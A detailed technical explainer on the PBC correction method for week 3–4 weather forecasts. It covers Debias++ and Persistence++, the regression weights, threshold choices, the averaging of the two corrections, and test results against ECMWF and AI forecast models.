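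Debias++ can also average the forecasts that a model issued on several dates for the same target week. If Monday's forecast gave 25% and Thursday's gave 35%, Debias++ would start from 30%. It would average past forecasts in the same way before measuring their error. Mouatadid and colleagues tried 1, 7, 14, 28 and 42 issue dates. Combined with four windows and four choices of lead time, these made 80 settings for weeks 3–4. Guan and colleagues kept the option in the algorithm but tried only settings with a single issue date.

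The paper doesn't explain why Debias++ uses a single issue date instead of averaging forecasts from several. Older forecasts start from older information, and an ensemble of 51 or 101 members already averages out much of the random variation, so there may have been little to gain. But averaging would have toned down forecasts that changed a lot from one issue date to the next, and nothing else in Debias++ does this.

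### What a fixed shift cannot correct

For a given cell, threshold and target date, Debias++ would apply the same shift to any forecast, whether 5% or 60% of the ensemble members were below the threshold, except that the result must stay between 0 and 1. This is a drawback even for the simplest kind of error, a constant offset in degrees.

The model in the earlier example always runs two degrees too cold. Its raw cumulative probabilities were 0.25, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.90, when they should have been 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.70. Because the model's own thresholds are two degrees lower than the observed ones, its past forecasts put 40, 60 and 80% of weeks below the first three observed thresholds. If they put 95% below the fourth, and the observed frequencies are the usual 20, 40, 60 and 80%, Debias++ subtracts 20 points at each of the first three thresholds and 15 at the last, which gives 0.05,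 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

Subtracting the average error recovers most of the lost skill, raising the expected RPSS from −0.13 to 0.07. Operational debiasing gets 0.08 because it restores the correct probabilities exactly. A two-degree offset moves many ensemble members across a threshold when the ensemble is centered near it and hardly any when the ensemble is far away, so the right correction in probability depends on the forecast. Operational debiasing accounts for this by changing the thresholds, while subtracting a constant makes the same correction to every forecast.

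Errors that depend on the weather situation can cancel out in the average. Suppose a model overstates the chance of a cold week by ten points during El Niño and understates it by ten points during La Niña. If the past 20 years contain equal numbers of both, the average error is zero and Debias++ makes no correction. If the error has changed steadily over the years, the correction reflects what it was about ten years ago, because all 20 years count equally.

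Overconfidence is probably the most important error that Debias++ misses at this range, where the real signal is weak. The correction keeps the full difference between today's forecast and the model's usual one, however unreliable such differences have been in the past. Suppose that the true chance moves by only a fraction b of that difference. At a threshold where today's forecast is d away from the model's average, the two expected penalties are

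with Debias++: (1 − b)² × d²

with the observed frequency alone: b² × d²

Debias++ therefore does better than the observed frequency only if b is above one half. If the model raises its chance of a cold week by 20 points when only eight are justified, Debias++ leaves the forecast 12 points too high, whereas the observed frequency would be only eight points too low. Guan and colleagues found that Debias++ on its own improved the raw ECMWF forecasts for every variable and lead time, but removing the average error can improve a forecast a great deal and still leave it too confident. Correcting this requires multiplying the difference by b, which can be estimated from the past forecasts and outcomes that Debias++ already collects.

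## Persistence++: a regression on forecast, climate and recent weather

Persistence++ uses linear regression on past cases to estimate how much of a forecast's departure from normal to keep. Linear regression predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of inputs, using the weights that would have given the smallest squared errors in the past. The inputs also include recent weather, which gives the method its name, because a "persistence" forecast in meteorology predicts that current conditions will continue.

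### The five weights

For each grid cell and threshold, Guan and colleagues calculate

corrected F = w₀ + w₁C + w₂R₁ + w₃R₂ + w₄F, limited to the range 0 to 1

- F is the model's probability that the target week will fall below the threshold.
- C is the share of the past 20 years in which the week starting on the same calendar date fell below its threshold.
- R₁ is 1 if the latest complete week fell below its threshold and 0 otherwise.
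- R₂ is the same for a week further back.

The constant w₀ and the other four weights are the values that minimize

sum over past weeks of (O − w₀ − w₁C − w₂R₁ − w₃R₂ − w₄F)²

where O is 1 if the past week fell below its threshold and 0 if it did not. The researchers refit the weights each day, again using only completed weeks.

A global grid with 1.5-degree spacing has 240 × 121 = 29,040 cells, so pressure at one lead time requires about 580,000 weights. But each fit estimates only five of them. Unlike Debias++, Persistence++ uses weeks from the whole year, so 20 years provide about 1,000 separate weeks. Estimating five weights from 1,000 independent cases lowers expected RPSS by about 5/1,000, or 0.005, roughly the same loss as with the widest Debias++ window. The drawback of fitting on the whole year is that the weights are the same in January and July.

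C averages only 20 outcomes, so it is typically off by nine percentage points. If the true frequency varies by about three points over the year, most of the variation in C is noise, and least squares will give C a weight of only about 0.1. The constant then carries most of the information about how common the event is. Where the record is too short to supply an outcome for C, Guan and colleagues fill in the nominal frequency, such as 20% for the lowest threshold.

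### Why squared error is the right loss

The earlier versions of Persistence++, in *SubseasonalClimateUSA* (2021) and in ABC, fitted temperature in degrees and precipitation in millimeters. ABC's skill score was a correlation, so the regression was not optimizing the score the researchers used to evaluate it.

PBC's regressions minimize the same error that the RPS measures. The RPS for a single week is the sum of (F − O)² over the four thresholds, and the regression at each threshold minimizes the sum of its (F − O)² over past weeks. The four regressions share no weights, so fitting them separately still minimizes the cell's total RPS over those weeks. The climatology total in the RPSS formula doesn't depend on the weights, so the lowest total RPS also gives the highest RPSS.

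Logistic regression is the more common tool for 0-or-1 outcomes, and it always gives a probability between 0 and 1. But its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than squared error does. If an event does not happen, raising its forecast probability from 90% to 99% doubles the logarithmic penalty but raises the squared penalty by only about a fifth, from 0.81 to 0.98. Using the logarithmic loss would therefore worsen the RPS somewhat in order to avoid such mistakes. The difference is probably small at this range, where good forecasts are seldom that confident.

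Several simpler forecasts are special cases of the formula. Setting w₄ to 1 and the other weights to 0 returns the model's own probability, and setting w₀ to the nominal frequency and the others to 0 returns climatology. Persistence++ therefore can't score worse than either on the weeks used for fitting. It may score worse on new weeks, because the weights contain noise and the model or the climate may have changed.

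### Which recent weeks the regression uses

In the earlier example of a forecast issued on March 5, 2020, for the week starting March 23, R₁ comes from the week of February 27 to March 4 and R₂ from the week of February 9 to 15.

In the algorithm, the week for R₁ starts ℓ + 6 days before the target week and the week for R₂ starts 2ℓ + 5 days before it, where ℓ is the lead time:

| | Week 3 (ℓ = 19) | Week 4 (ℓ = 26) |
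|---|---|---|
| Week used for R₁ | 25 to 19 days before the target starts | 32 to 26 days before |
| Week used for R₂ | 43 to 37 days before | 57 to 51 days before |

The paper's prose description gives these offsets with the opposite sign, as ℓ − 6 and 2ℓ − 5. The algorithm's version is the usable one, because for week 3 the prose version would start the first week 13 days before the target. That is five days after the forecast, so that week's weather could not have been observed when the forecast was made.

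R₁ comes from the same week for both lead times, so it is one week further from the week 4 target than from the week 3 target. R₂ comes from the week that would have been the latest complete one for a forecast issued 18 days earlier (for week 3) or 25 days earlier (for week 4).

This scheme treats ERA5 as available as soon as a week ends, although ECMWF publishes the data several days later. In ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar* (2025), the competing team CMAandFDU said that its AI model Fengshun used only each Monday's starting conditions because of this delay. Moving R₁ back by a few days would probably change little, because an influence that is still useful after 25 days is likely to fade slowly.

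### An example with invented weights

Suppose that for the lowest temperature threshold in one cell, the regression gives

corrected F = 0.07 + 0.10C + 0.08R₁ + 0.03R₂ + 0.40F

These weights are invented, but they are consistent. If the model's average probability is 20% and the event has happened in 19% of weeks, putting those averages into the formula gives 0.19, which matches how often the event has happened.

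Now suppose the model gives a 40% chance of a week in the coldest fifth, 20 points above its average. With the other inputs near their averages, the corrected chance is about 27%, eight points above the observed frequency. Debias++ would have kept all 20 points. Persistence++ keeps two-fifths of them because, in this example, each 10-point rise in the forecast has tended to come with a four-point rise in the observed frequency.

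The recent weeks then move the result up or down. With C at 0.20, the corrected probabilities are:

| Model's chance of a cold week | Neither recent week cold | Only the latest week cold | Both cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 19% | 22% |
| 20% | 17% | 25% | 28% |
| 40% | 25% | 33% | 36% |

The weight of 0.08 on R₁ means that, with the other inputs equal, cold weeks have been eight percentage points more common when the latest complete week was also cold. If R₁ were the only input, it would reduce the squared error at this threshold by just 0.08², or 0.6%. But a good RPSS is about 0.08, so an extra 0.006 is useful.

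The corrected probabilities in the table also span a much narrower range than the model's. With C at 0.20, the highest is 60%, when every ensemble member falls below the threshold and both recent weeks were cold. The lowest is 9%, whereas Debias++ can reach 0%.

Recent warmth works the same way. At the highest threshold, R₁ is 0 only if the latest week was in the warmest fifth. When R₁ is 0, a positive weight on it lowers the predicted chance of staying below the threshold and raises that of another very warm week.

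The regression can use the tendency of warm or cold weeks to follow one another without modeling its cause. Mouatadid and colleagues list soil moisture, sea ice and El Niño among the influences that help forecasting at this range and that weather models represent imperfectly. Wet soil, for example, keeps the air cooler because some of the sun's energy goes into evaporation. If a model dries its soil too quickly, its forecasts will miss some of that cooling. Cool weeks will then follow other cool weeks more often than the forecasts imply, and least squares will give R₁ a positive weight. If the model already handles the soil well, F contains the same information and R₁ will get little weight.

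Persistence++ uses no direct measurements of the soil, though. The temperature regression uses only earlier temperatures, and the rain regression only earlier rain. Each regression also uses only its own threshold, so at the lowest threshold a slightly cool week and a record heat wave both count as 0.

### Observed thresholds or the model's own

The outcomes O, the frequency C and the recent weeks R₁ and R₂ always use the observed thresholds. For the forecast F, Guan and colleagues count ensemble members against either the observed thresholds or, as in operational debiasing, those from the model's hindcasts. The choice depends on which forecasts they are correcting. These include forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based model, AIFS-SUBS (ECMWF's AI model for this range) and PoET (a neural network that corrects the members of ECMWF's ensemble).

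| Forecasts | Temperature | Rain | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | Model's own | Observed | Model's own |
| AIFS-SUBS | Model's own | Model's own | Model's own |
| PoET | Observed | Observed | Observed |

The regression uses the same weights all year, but for ECMWF's temperature and pressure forecasts, the model's own thresholds make up for this. If a model runs two degrees too cold in winter and two degrees too warm in summer, F calculated with observed thresholds is too high in winter and too low in summer, and a single constant can't correct both. The model's own thresholds change with the date, so they remove the seasonal offset before the regression begins. Persistence++ then mainly has to correct overconfidence, which operational debiasing leaves in place.

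PoET doesn't need this step because its developers trained it to match ERA5. According to slides from ECMWF's 2025 webinar, PoET's week 3 temperature forecasts for 2024 scored 0.19 against the observed thresholds, while ECMWF's raw forecasts scored −0.08.

Rain is different because operational debiasing makes ECMWF's forecasts worse. Guan and colleagues report an RPSS of 0.023 for the raw rain forecasts over 2016–2024 and close to zero after debiasing. In ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026), Lu Peng of the Jiangsu Climate Center reported something similar with a separate system. The system calculated two sets of rain probabilities from ECMWF's forecasts, one with hindcast thresholds and one with ERA5 thresholds, and made no other correction to the rain amounts. The ERA5 version did significantly better. This is independent support, but it covers only one winter.

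Lu also found that a blend of the two versions beat climatology over a larger share of the map than either did alone. The hindcast version may therefore contain information that the ERA5 version lacks. Persistence++ could take both as inputs with one more weight.

Part of the advantage of observed thresholds may come from chance errors in the thresholds. Each one is based on 100 overlapping weekly values, which hold about as much information as 36 separate weeks. The true chance of falling below the lowest threshold will therefore typically be six or seven percentage points away from 20%. If a threshold happens to be too high, both observations and ensemble members fall below it more often, so the raw forecast moves in the right direction. Hindcast thresholds come from a much larger sample of the model's weather and don't share the error. By this estimate, a forecast based only on the true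 frequencies would have an RPSS of about 0.03, close to that of the raw rain forecasts. The same effect exists for temperature, but there the model's offsets can outweigh it.

In a warming climate, using the model's own thresholds adds noise to F. Guan and colleagues compare all 20 years of hindcasts for a given date with one set of thresholds taken from those same years, but they compare each observed week with the 20 years before it. With warming of 0.3 °C per decade, the newest hindcasts are almost 0.6 °C warmer than the oldest, so the old hindcasts look cold and the new ones warm, while the observed outcomes show no such drift. This noise probably makes the forecast's weight somewhat too small, mostly in the tropics, where temperatures vary little from week to week.

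### Why the weights cannot adapt to the situation

In a weighted sum, the amount each input adds doesn't depend on the other inputs. In the example, a cold latest week adds eight points whether the model's forecast is 5% or 40%, and whether it is El Niño or La Niña. How useful a forecast is probably does depend on such conditions. In the earlier US tests, ABC's advantage over debiased ECMWF varied with the Madden–Julian Oscillation and with large-scale pressure patterns.

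Suppose the right weight on F is 0.7 in the 40% of weeks when some climate pattern makes the model reliable, and 0.2 in the rest. If the forecasts vary equally in both groups, the regression will assign F the average weight, 0.4. It will discard useful information in the reliable weeks and keep too much noise in the others. Switching between the two weights would increase the forecast's contribution to the score by 38%, because that contribution grows with the square of the weight.

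The formula could handle this with an extra input, such as F multiplied by 1 during the favorable pattern and by 0 otherwise. But someone would have to identify the pattern first. The Madden–Julian Oscillation has eight phases, and a separate weight for each would be fitted to only about 125 weeks. A search through many patterns would also find some that had helped only by chance. With a signal this weak, a fixed weight may do better than a flexible one. Persistence++ alone beat operational debiasing on five of the six combinations of variable and lead time.

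### Small ensembles in training, large ones in use

Most of the past forecasts available for training are hindcasts with 11 members, but Persistence++ applies the resulting weights to ensembles of 51 or 101. The difference in ensemble size hardly matters for Debias++, but in a regression, noise in an input shrinks that input's weight toward zero.

To see how large the effect could be, take a perfectly calibrated model with an average probability of 20% at the lowest threshold. Suppose that an unlimited ensemble would give probabilities that typically vary by ten points from week to week. The best weight on F would then be 1. With a limited number of members, counting noise lowers it:

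| Members | Typical counting noise | Best weight on F |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11.7 points | 0.42 |
| 51 | 5.4 points | 0.77 |
| 101 | 3.9 points | 0.87 |

A weight learned only from 11-member hindcasts would be about half the best value for a 101-member ensemble. Persistence++ would then lose about a quarter of the skill the forecast could contribute.

The actual loss should be smaller because the training data also include past real-time forecasts, according to the team's entry on ECMWF's *MicroEnsemble* page. If a third of the cases had 51 members and the rest had 11, the weight would be about 0.50 and the loss about 18%. The problem would have been worst in the first test years, when few real-time forecasts had accumulated.

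This is an inference from how regression works, and the size of the effect in PBC is unknown. But counting noise clearly matters at this range. When Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2025) adjusted the scores of six centers' physics-based models for ensemble size in *The AI Weather Quest*, the Korean and Japanese models went from scoring below climatology to scoring above it for temperature and pressure.

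The AI forecasts have a similar mismatch. Guan and colleagues generated AIFS-SUBS hindcasts with 10 members and forecasts with 100. PoET was also trained on 10-member hindcasts and runs on 100 members. Its developers describe it as "agnostic to ensemble size", meaning it accepts any number of members. A Persistence++ weight fitted to small ensembles would still be too low for large ones.

A correction should be fairly simple, because the counting noise depends only on the probability and the number of ensemble members. Forecasters could estimate the noise in the training data, work out what the weight would be without it, and then reduce that weight to suit the ensemble they are using. The published algorithm does not include this correction.

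## How the two corrections are combined, and what each contributes

Debias++ and Persistence++ each produce four corrected probabilities for every cell and week. PBC repairs any set that is internally inconsistent and then averages the two sets.

### Repairing contradictory probabilities

A week colder than the lowest threshold is also colder than the second, so cumulative probabilities must never fall from one threshold to the next. Probabilities calculated by counting ensemble members always meet this requirement. Mouatadid and colleagues made probabilities from ABC by shifting whole members, so the only impossible results they had to fix were negative rain amounts, which they replaced with zero. PBC corrects each threshold separately, which doesn't guarantee that the probabilities stay in order.

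Suppose 35% of the ensemble members fall below the lowest threshold and 40% fall below the second, which gives the second quintile a 5% chance. If Debias++ subtracts 13 percentage points at the lowest threshold and 20 at the second, the results are 22% and 20%, and the second quintile has a chance of −2%. This happens when the model usually overstates a quintile's chance by more than the chance it gives that quintile today. Persistence++ can also produce negative chances because each threshold has its own five weights.

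Guan and colleagues remove any decreases with isotonic regression, which finds the closest sequence that never decreases, measured by squared distance. When a smaller value follows a larger one, the method replaces both with their average, so 0.22 and 0.20 become 0.21 and 0.21. If that average is lower than the value before it, the method includes that value in the average too. For example, 0.22, 0.23, 0.18 and 0.60 become 0.21, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.60.

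This repair can't worsen a correction's score, whatever the weather. For the five possible outcomes, the O values in the RPS formula run from 1, 1, 1, 1 for the coldest quintile to 0, 0, 0, 0 for the warmest. None of these sequences decreases, so each is also a valid forecast that gives one quintile a probability of 100%. All other valid forecasts are weighted averages of these five. The valid forecasts therefore form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays within the set.

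Someone standing outside a round field who walks to the nearest point on its edge gets closer to every point in the field. The same is true of any convex set, and the RPS is the squared distance between forecast and outcome. If F is the original forecast and F* the repaired one,

RPS of F* ≤ RPS of F − sum of (F − F*)²

In the example, the repair moves two values by 0.01 each, so the score must improve by at least 0.0002. At the two thresholds involved, the penalties are:

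| The week falls | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Below both thresholds | 1.2484 | 1.2482 |
| Between them | 0.6884 | 0.6682 |
| Above both | 0.0884 | 0.0882 |

The repaired forecast still gives the quintile between the thresholds zero probability, which is rarely right. Swapping the two numbers, to 0.20 and 0.22, would give it 2% and would score better on average if its true probability were above 1%. But the other correction usually gives that quintile some probability, so the average of the two corrections does too.

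The guarantee applies to each correction separately and doesn't quite extend to their average. If Persistence++ gives 0.20 and 0.40 at the same two thresholds, the average is 0.21 and 0.30 without the repair and 0.205 and 0.305 with it. When the week's outcome is above both thresholds, the repair raises the penalty from 0.1341 to 0.1351. The repair still lowers the penalty on average as long as the true chance of the outcome falling in the quintile between the thresholds is more than about 10%.

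### Why averaging helps

Write D for the Debias++ probability at one threshold and P for the Persistence++ probability. The squared error of their average is

((D + P)/2 − O)² = ½(D − O)² + ½(P − O)² − ¼(D − P)²

The average forecast's score is therefore always better than the mean of the two scores by a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts. The last term doesn't contain O, so this benefit is the same whatever the weather turns out to be.

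In the earlier example, the model gave a 40% chance of a week in the coldest fifth, 20 points above its usual forecast. Debias++ would correct this to 39% and Persistence++ to about 27%, so PBC would forecast their average, 33%. If the week is cold, the squared errors of the two corrected forecasts are 0.372 and 0.533, with a mean of 0.4525, while PBC's squared error is 0.4489. The difference is 0.0036, a quarter of the square of the 0.12 gap between the two forecasts. Climatology's expected penalty at this threshold is 0.16, so the gain is worth about 0.02 on the skill scale.

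That would be a large gain for a subseasonal forecast, but the two corrections won't usually be so far apart. If they typically differ by five points at every threshold, averaging adds only about 0.003 to the mean of their RPSS values.

Averaging can also do worse than the better of the two forecasts. If Persistence++ scored 0.08 and Debias++ scored 0.05, the mean of their scores would be 0.065, and their probabilities would have to differ by about 11 percentage points at each threshold for the averaged forecast just to match Persistence++.

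Lu Peng's competition entry, which blended two sets of probabilities made from ECMWF's forecasts, shows both possibilities. The slides for ECMWF's winter webinar compare it with ECMWF's own debiased forecasts, which correspond to one of the two sets:

| | Lu's blend, week 3 | ECMWF, week 3 | Lu's blend, week 4 | ECMWF, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
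| Rain | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.046 | −0.005 |
| Pressure | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.020 |

For pressure, the second set came from subtracting the forecast's average error over the previous three weeks. If the weeks are independent, averaging three of them still leaves nearly 60% of a single week's random error. Blending in this noisy correction probably explains why the pressure forecasts got worse.

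PBC's two parts are better suited to averaging because they have different weaknesses. Debias++ adjusts to the season but keeps the full difference between today's forecast and the model's usual one. Persistence++ scales that difference down but uses the same weights all year.

Persistence++ probably puts too little weight on the forecast because it learns mostly from 11-member hindcasts, and averaging may also help offset this. In the earlier example of a perfectly calibrated model, the regression learned a weight of about 0.50, when the best weight for a 101-member ensemble was 0.87. Debias++ in effect uses a weight of 1, so the average uses 0.75. This would reduce the lost share of the forecast's potential contribution from about 18% to about 2%. If the model is very overconfident, though, the best weight is much lower, and the average weight can be too high.

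The probabilistic version of ABC was already an average of this kind, because pooling ensemble members has the same effect as averaging their cumulative probabilities. But Climatology++, which supplied a third of ABC's single-value forecast, contributed only one of the 103 pooled values, or less than 1% of the weight. PBC has no separate Climatology++ component, though both of its corrections still use historical frequencies.

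### Daily retraining with only the data available

Guan and colleagues retrain PBC for each day of the test period. Retraining adds data from newly completed weeks to the Debias++ averages and the Persistence++ regressions, and moves forward the three-year period used to choose the Debias++ window. One more week makes little difference to a regression fitted to 20 years of data, so the corrections change slowly and would probably take some time to adjust to an upgrade of ECMWF's model.

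PBC may learn only from weeks that were complete when a forecast went out. For a forecast issued on March 5, 2020, it can't learn from any week 3 forecast issued after February 9. For week 4, the cutoff is February 2.

Without this rule, the test could badly overstate PBC's skill. The target week in that example starts on March 23, and the week starting on March 22 shares six of its seven days. If researchers randomly split the dates into training and test sets, Debias++ could average in the outcomes of such overlapping weeks, and so use part of the outcome it is meant to predict. Scores are low at this range, so even a small leak could look like a major advance.

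The rule covers the numbers PBC learns from data, but not the researchers' design decisions, such as counting ECMWF's rain forecasts against the observed thresholds. Forecasts submitted before the weather happens, as in the AI Weather Quest, are a better check on those decisions.

Running the method live also caused practical problems. On ECMWF's page for the team, the developers report that they received ECMWF's forecasts late and had to produce all their competition entries on weekends. They also couldn't reproduce the observations used for scoring. The version they built from a public data service always differed from the official one "by a significant margin", so PBC was learning to match different observations from those that would determine its score. The developers hope to make the system handle corrupted and missing data better.

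### Computing cost

PBC is "inexpensive when compared with" running a large ensemble, according to Guan and colleagues, who give no running times. The best available figures are the broad ranges on ECMWF's team page, which lists the most hardware the team used for either development or forecasting:

| Entry | Method | Processors (CPUs) | Graphics processors (GPUs) | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
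| StillLearning | PBC applied to ECMWF's model | 8–48 | Fewer than 4 | Small cluster |
| Huracan | PoET | 48–1,000 | 64–256 | Cloud |

These ranges don't include how long the hardware ran, so they can't be used to calculate a cost per forecast. MicroDuet, which combines the PBC correction with the neural network, is listed with the same hardware as Huracan, and only the PBC correction is low-cost.

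PBC needs little arithmetic. Correcting pressure at one lead time requires 29,040 × 4 = 116,160 regressions. Even with a training case for every day of 20 years, fitting them all from scratch takes roughly 17 billion multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in seconds or perhaps a minute. Reading the past forecasts from disk would probably take longer. PoET takes in 85 weather quantities, and its developers named data processing as their biggest challenge, with datasets running to terabytes.

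PBC requires little extra computation partly because ECMWF already runs hindcasts for operational debiasing. Every two days, the center runs 220 ensemble members for its hindcasts, slightly more than the 202 it runs for its current forecasts. A center with no hindcasts would have to run them or wait until it had a long enough archive of past forecasts.

### What each part contributes

Guan and colleagues also scored Debias++ and Persistence++ separately. The six targets are temperature, rain and pressure, each for week 3 and week 4. The test on ECMWF's model used 939 dates from 2016 to 2024.

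Debias++ and Persistence++ each beat the raw forecast on all six targets. Persistence++ alone also beat operational debiasing on every target except week 4 pressure, while Debias++ contributed less. The repair step probably adds little to these scores, since a repair as small as the one in the example improves the RPS by only 0.0002 in most weeks, compared with an average RPS of 0.80 for climatology.

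The smaller contribution from Debias++ makes sense because operational debiasing already removes most of the model's average error. It even corrects a constant offset in degrees slightly better than Debias++ does. The forecast can be improved mainly by better estimating how far it should depart from normal, and of the three methods, only Persistence++ estimates this.

But Persistence++ has a head start in this comparison. For temperature and pressure, it uses probabilities counted against the model's own thresholds, so operational debiasing has already corrected its input, while Debias++ starts from the raw forecast. On these targets, the lead of Persistence++ over operational debiasing therefore measures what the regression adds, but its lead over Debias++ also includes the benefit of better input.

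Operational debiasing removes nearly all the skill of the raw rain forecasts, while PBC roughly triples the raw forecasts' skill. About a third of PBC's advantage over operational debiasing therefore comes from going back to the observed thresholds, which requires no learning.

The most informative exception is week 4 pressure, where Persistence++ did worse than operational debiasing. It could have matched operational debiasing by giving the forecast a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0, so the weights it learned from past weeks didn't suit the new weeks. The small hindcast ensembles could have made the weight on the forecast too low, or the problem could be that the weights can't change with the season. PBC still beat operational debiasing on this target, so adding Debias++ must have helped, even though it was the weaker part overall.

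The results differ for PoET: Debias++ improved its forecasts on all six targets, and Persistence++ helped most with rain. PoET's neural network already corrects ECMWF's ensemble, but it shares its weights across the whole map, and its developers say they trained it on a relatively small set of hindcasts. It may therefore leave local errors that Debias++ can remove cell by cell. Rain is the hardest of the three quantities to forecast, so PoET's rain forecasts are probably the most overconfident, which gives Persistence++ more to correct.

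This second test covers only 2024, with 104 dates for week 3 and 107 for week 4, and many of the forecasts are for neighboring weeks with similar weather. So the relative importance of the two parts could easily change in another year.

Together, the two tests suggest that most of PBC's gain comes from better use of information already in the original forecast. The only new information about current conditions is whether two recent weeks fell below each threshold. It isn't clear how much those weeks add, because the researchers tested Persistence++ only as a whole. Testing it without the recent weeks would separate their contribution from that of making the forecast less extreme.

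## Nine years of corrected ECMWF physics-based forecasts

The largest test of PBC covers ECMWF's physics-based forecasts from 2016 to 2024. Guan and colleagues scored every target week that began on a Monday or Friday, leaving out February 29, for a total of 939 target dates. They used those two days because, until June 2023, ECMWF issued these forecasts on Thursdays and Mondays, so weeks 3 and 4 began on a Monday or a Friday. They kept the same days after ECMWF switched to daily forecasts. They retrained PBC as if it were running live, using only data available on each issue date.

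### Gains over the raw and debiased forecasts

PBC scored higher than both the raw and the operationally debiased forecasts for all three quantities and both lead times:

| | Raw forecast | After operational debiasing | PBC's gain over debiasing | Score with PBC | Grid cells where PBC beat debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Below 0 | 0.07–0.10 | 26–37% | 0.09–0.14 | 91–92% |
| Rain | 0.023 | Near 0 | – | About 0.07 | 98% |
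| Pressure | Below 0 | 0.06–0.11 | 16–32% | 0.07–0.15 | 89–91% |

The PBC scores here follow from the published percentages. The paper's text doesn't match each percentage to a lead time, so the ranges are wider than the real spread.

For temperature and pressure, debiased forecasts are the fair baseline, because no center would issue the raw forecasts, whose scores are negative, without first correcting their offsets. For rain, the raw forecasts are the better baseline, because debiasing removes what little skill they have. PBC gains almost 0.05 over the raw rain forecasts, more than it gains over the debiased forecasts for either temperature or pressure.

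These are small changes in the odds. In a calibrated forecast shaped like the earlier example, raising the RPSS from 0.10 to 0.13 raises the chance given to the favored outer quintile from about 31% to 33%. Raising the RPSS from 0 to 0.07, as for rain, raises that chance from 20% to about 29%. Real forecasts vary around these figures, favoring one quintile more strongly in some weeks and hardly at all in others.

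In the grid-cell percentages, a cell counts as improved if PBC's score there was higher over the whole nine years, by any amount. The percentages don't measure the share of individual forecasts that improved, which must be much lower. Even the calibrated forecast in the earlier example, with an RPSS of 0.08, beats climatology in only 55% of weeks.

Neighboring cells also have similar weather, so success in 91% of them is much weaker evidence than thousands of independent successes would be. If the researchers counted all cells equally, the pressure figure gives too much weight to the polar regions, because half the cells on this grid lie poleward of 45 degrees, an area that covers only 29% of the Earth's surface. The 98% figure for rain comes from a comparison with forecasts that had almost no skill.

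### Could the gains be luck?

The 939 dates are far from independent. The week that starts on a Monday shares three days with the week that starts on the following Friday, which in turn shares four days with the next Monday's week. Some influences on the weather, such as El Niño, also last for months. A significance test that treated each date as a separate trial would make the results look much more certain than they are.

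Guan and colleagues therefore used a stationary block bootstrap, which builds alternative histories out of the real one:

1. Pick a random date and take a run of consecutive target dates from there. The length of the run is also random, around an average that the method estimates from the data.
2. Add more runs until the new history has as many dates as the original. Some dates will appear several times and others not at all.
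3. Score PBC and the forecast it is competing with on this history, and take the difference.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times.

Roughly speaking, the gain is significant at the 5% level if PBC does not score higher in fewer than 5% of these histories. The published version also adjusts for skew in the results. Using runs keeps neighboring dates together. Both forecasts are scored on the same dates, so an unusually predictable winter raises both scores and has little effect on the difference between them.

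The researchers describe PBC's gains over the raw and debiased forecasts as significant. But a bootstrap only resamples the weather of these nine years, which included only a few El Niño and La Niña events. It also doesn't rule out that some design choices happened to suit the test period, though forecasts built on PBC later won a real-time competition.

PBC also beat both versions of ECMWF's forecasts in every season. Each season has between 232 and 237 dates, but they come from only nine years. The researchers also report improvements across world regions. Their regional chart separately marks gains that are significant against only one of the two versions, so some regional results are probably less secure than the global ones.

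Maps of the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies also show that PBC reduced this gap in all five quintiles for all three quantities, and did so more effectively than operational debiasing for temperature and rain. This is reassuring but not surprising, because Debias++ subtracts the gap measured in earlier years.

### The comparison with FuXi-S2S

FuXi-S2S is a deep-learning model for subseasonal forecasts. In 2024 its developers reported that it outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at this range, so Guan and colleagues compared it with PBC-corrected ECMWF forecasts over 2017–2021. The corrected forecasts scored higher for every quantity and lead time, and in 99–100% of cells for temperature, 97–99% for rain and 96–100% for pressure.

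The two sets of forecasts mostly concern different weeks. PBC-ECMWF has 522 target dates, all Mondays and Fridays. FuXi-S2S has 514, and its weekdays changed over the years:

| Period | Start of FuXi-S2S target weeks |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Tuesday and Friday |
| 2018 | Wednesday and Saturday |
| 2019 | Thursday and Sunday |
| January–February 2020 | Monday and Friday |
| Rest of 2020 | Tuesday and Saturday |
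| 2021 | Wednesday and Sunday |

Only about 68 dates coincide under this schedule, so the researchers couldn't score both models on the same dates, as they had in their other tests. They calculated a separate confidence interval for each model.

The mismatch probably doesn't favor either model much. Both sets of forecasts cover the same five years at the same rate, and every FuXi-S2S week overlaps with a PBC-ECMWF week. The comparison loses some precision because chance differences in the weather don't cancel out as fully, but this hardly matters when almost every cell shows an improvement. Both models had 51 ensemble members in these years, so ensemble size isn't a problem either.

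A more important difference is that only the physics-based model had PBC. Guan and colleagues scored FuXi-S2S against thresholds from its own hindcasts for 2002–2016, which corrects it in much the same way as operational debiasing. The result therefore shows that a physics-based model with PBC can beat a leading AI model with a simpler correction, but not which model would be better if both had PBC.

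### What a small ensemble costs

Raw rain skill is only 0.023, so noise from counting ensemble members affects it noticeably. The calculated effect is −1/M for an ensemble of M members with no signal.

Suppose the members are random draws from past weather and have no relation to the coming week. Take a threshold that a fraction p of past weeks fell below. The share F of members below it averages p, with variance p(1 − p)/M. The outcome O, which is 1 or 0, also averages p, with variance p(1 − p). F and O are independent, so the variances add:

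expected (F − O)² = p(1 − p) + p(1 − p)/M

Climatology always forecasts p, so it incurs only the first term. The ensemble's penalty is larger by a factor of 1 + 1/M at every threshold, and therefore also in the total:

expected RPSS = 1 − (1 + 1/M) = −1/M

For 51 members, this is about −0.02.

*The discrete Brier and ranked probability skill scores* (Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller, 2007) found the same bias in simulated forecasts that had no skill by construction. It corrects the bias by adding a term D to climatology's RPS, equal to the extra penalty a random ensemble would incur. D is inversely proportional to the ensemble size M. For quintiles, the four thresholds contribute 0.16, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16, so D is 0.80/M, or about 0.016 for 51 members. A random ensemble of that size has an expected RPS of 0.816, and so does climatology after the adjustment, so the corrected skill is zero,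 in agreement with the calculation above.

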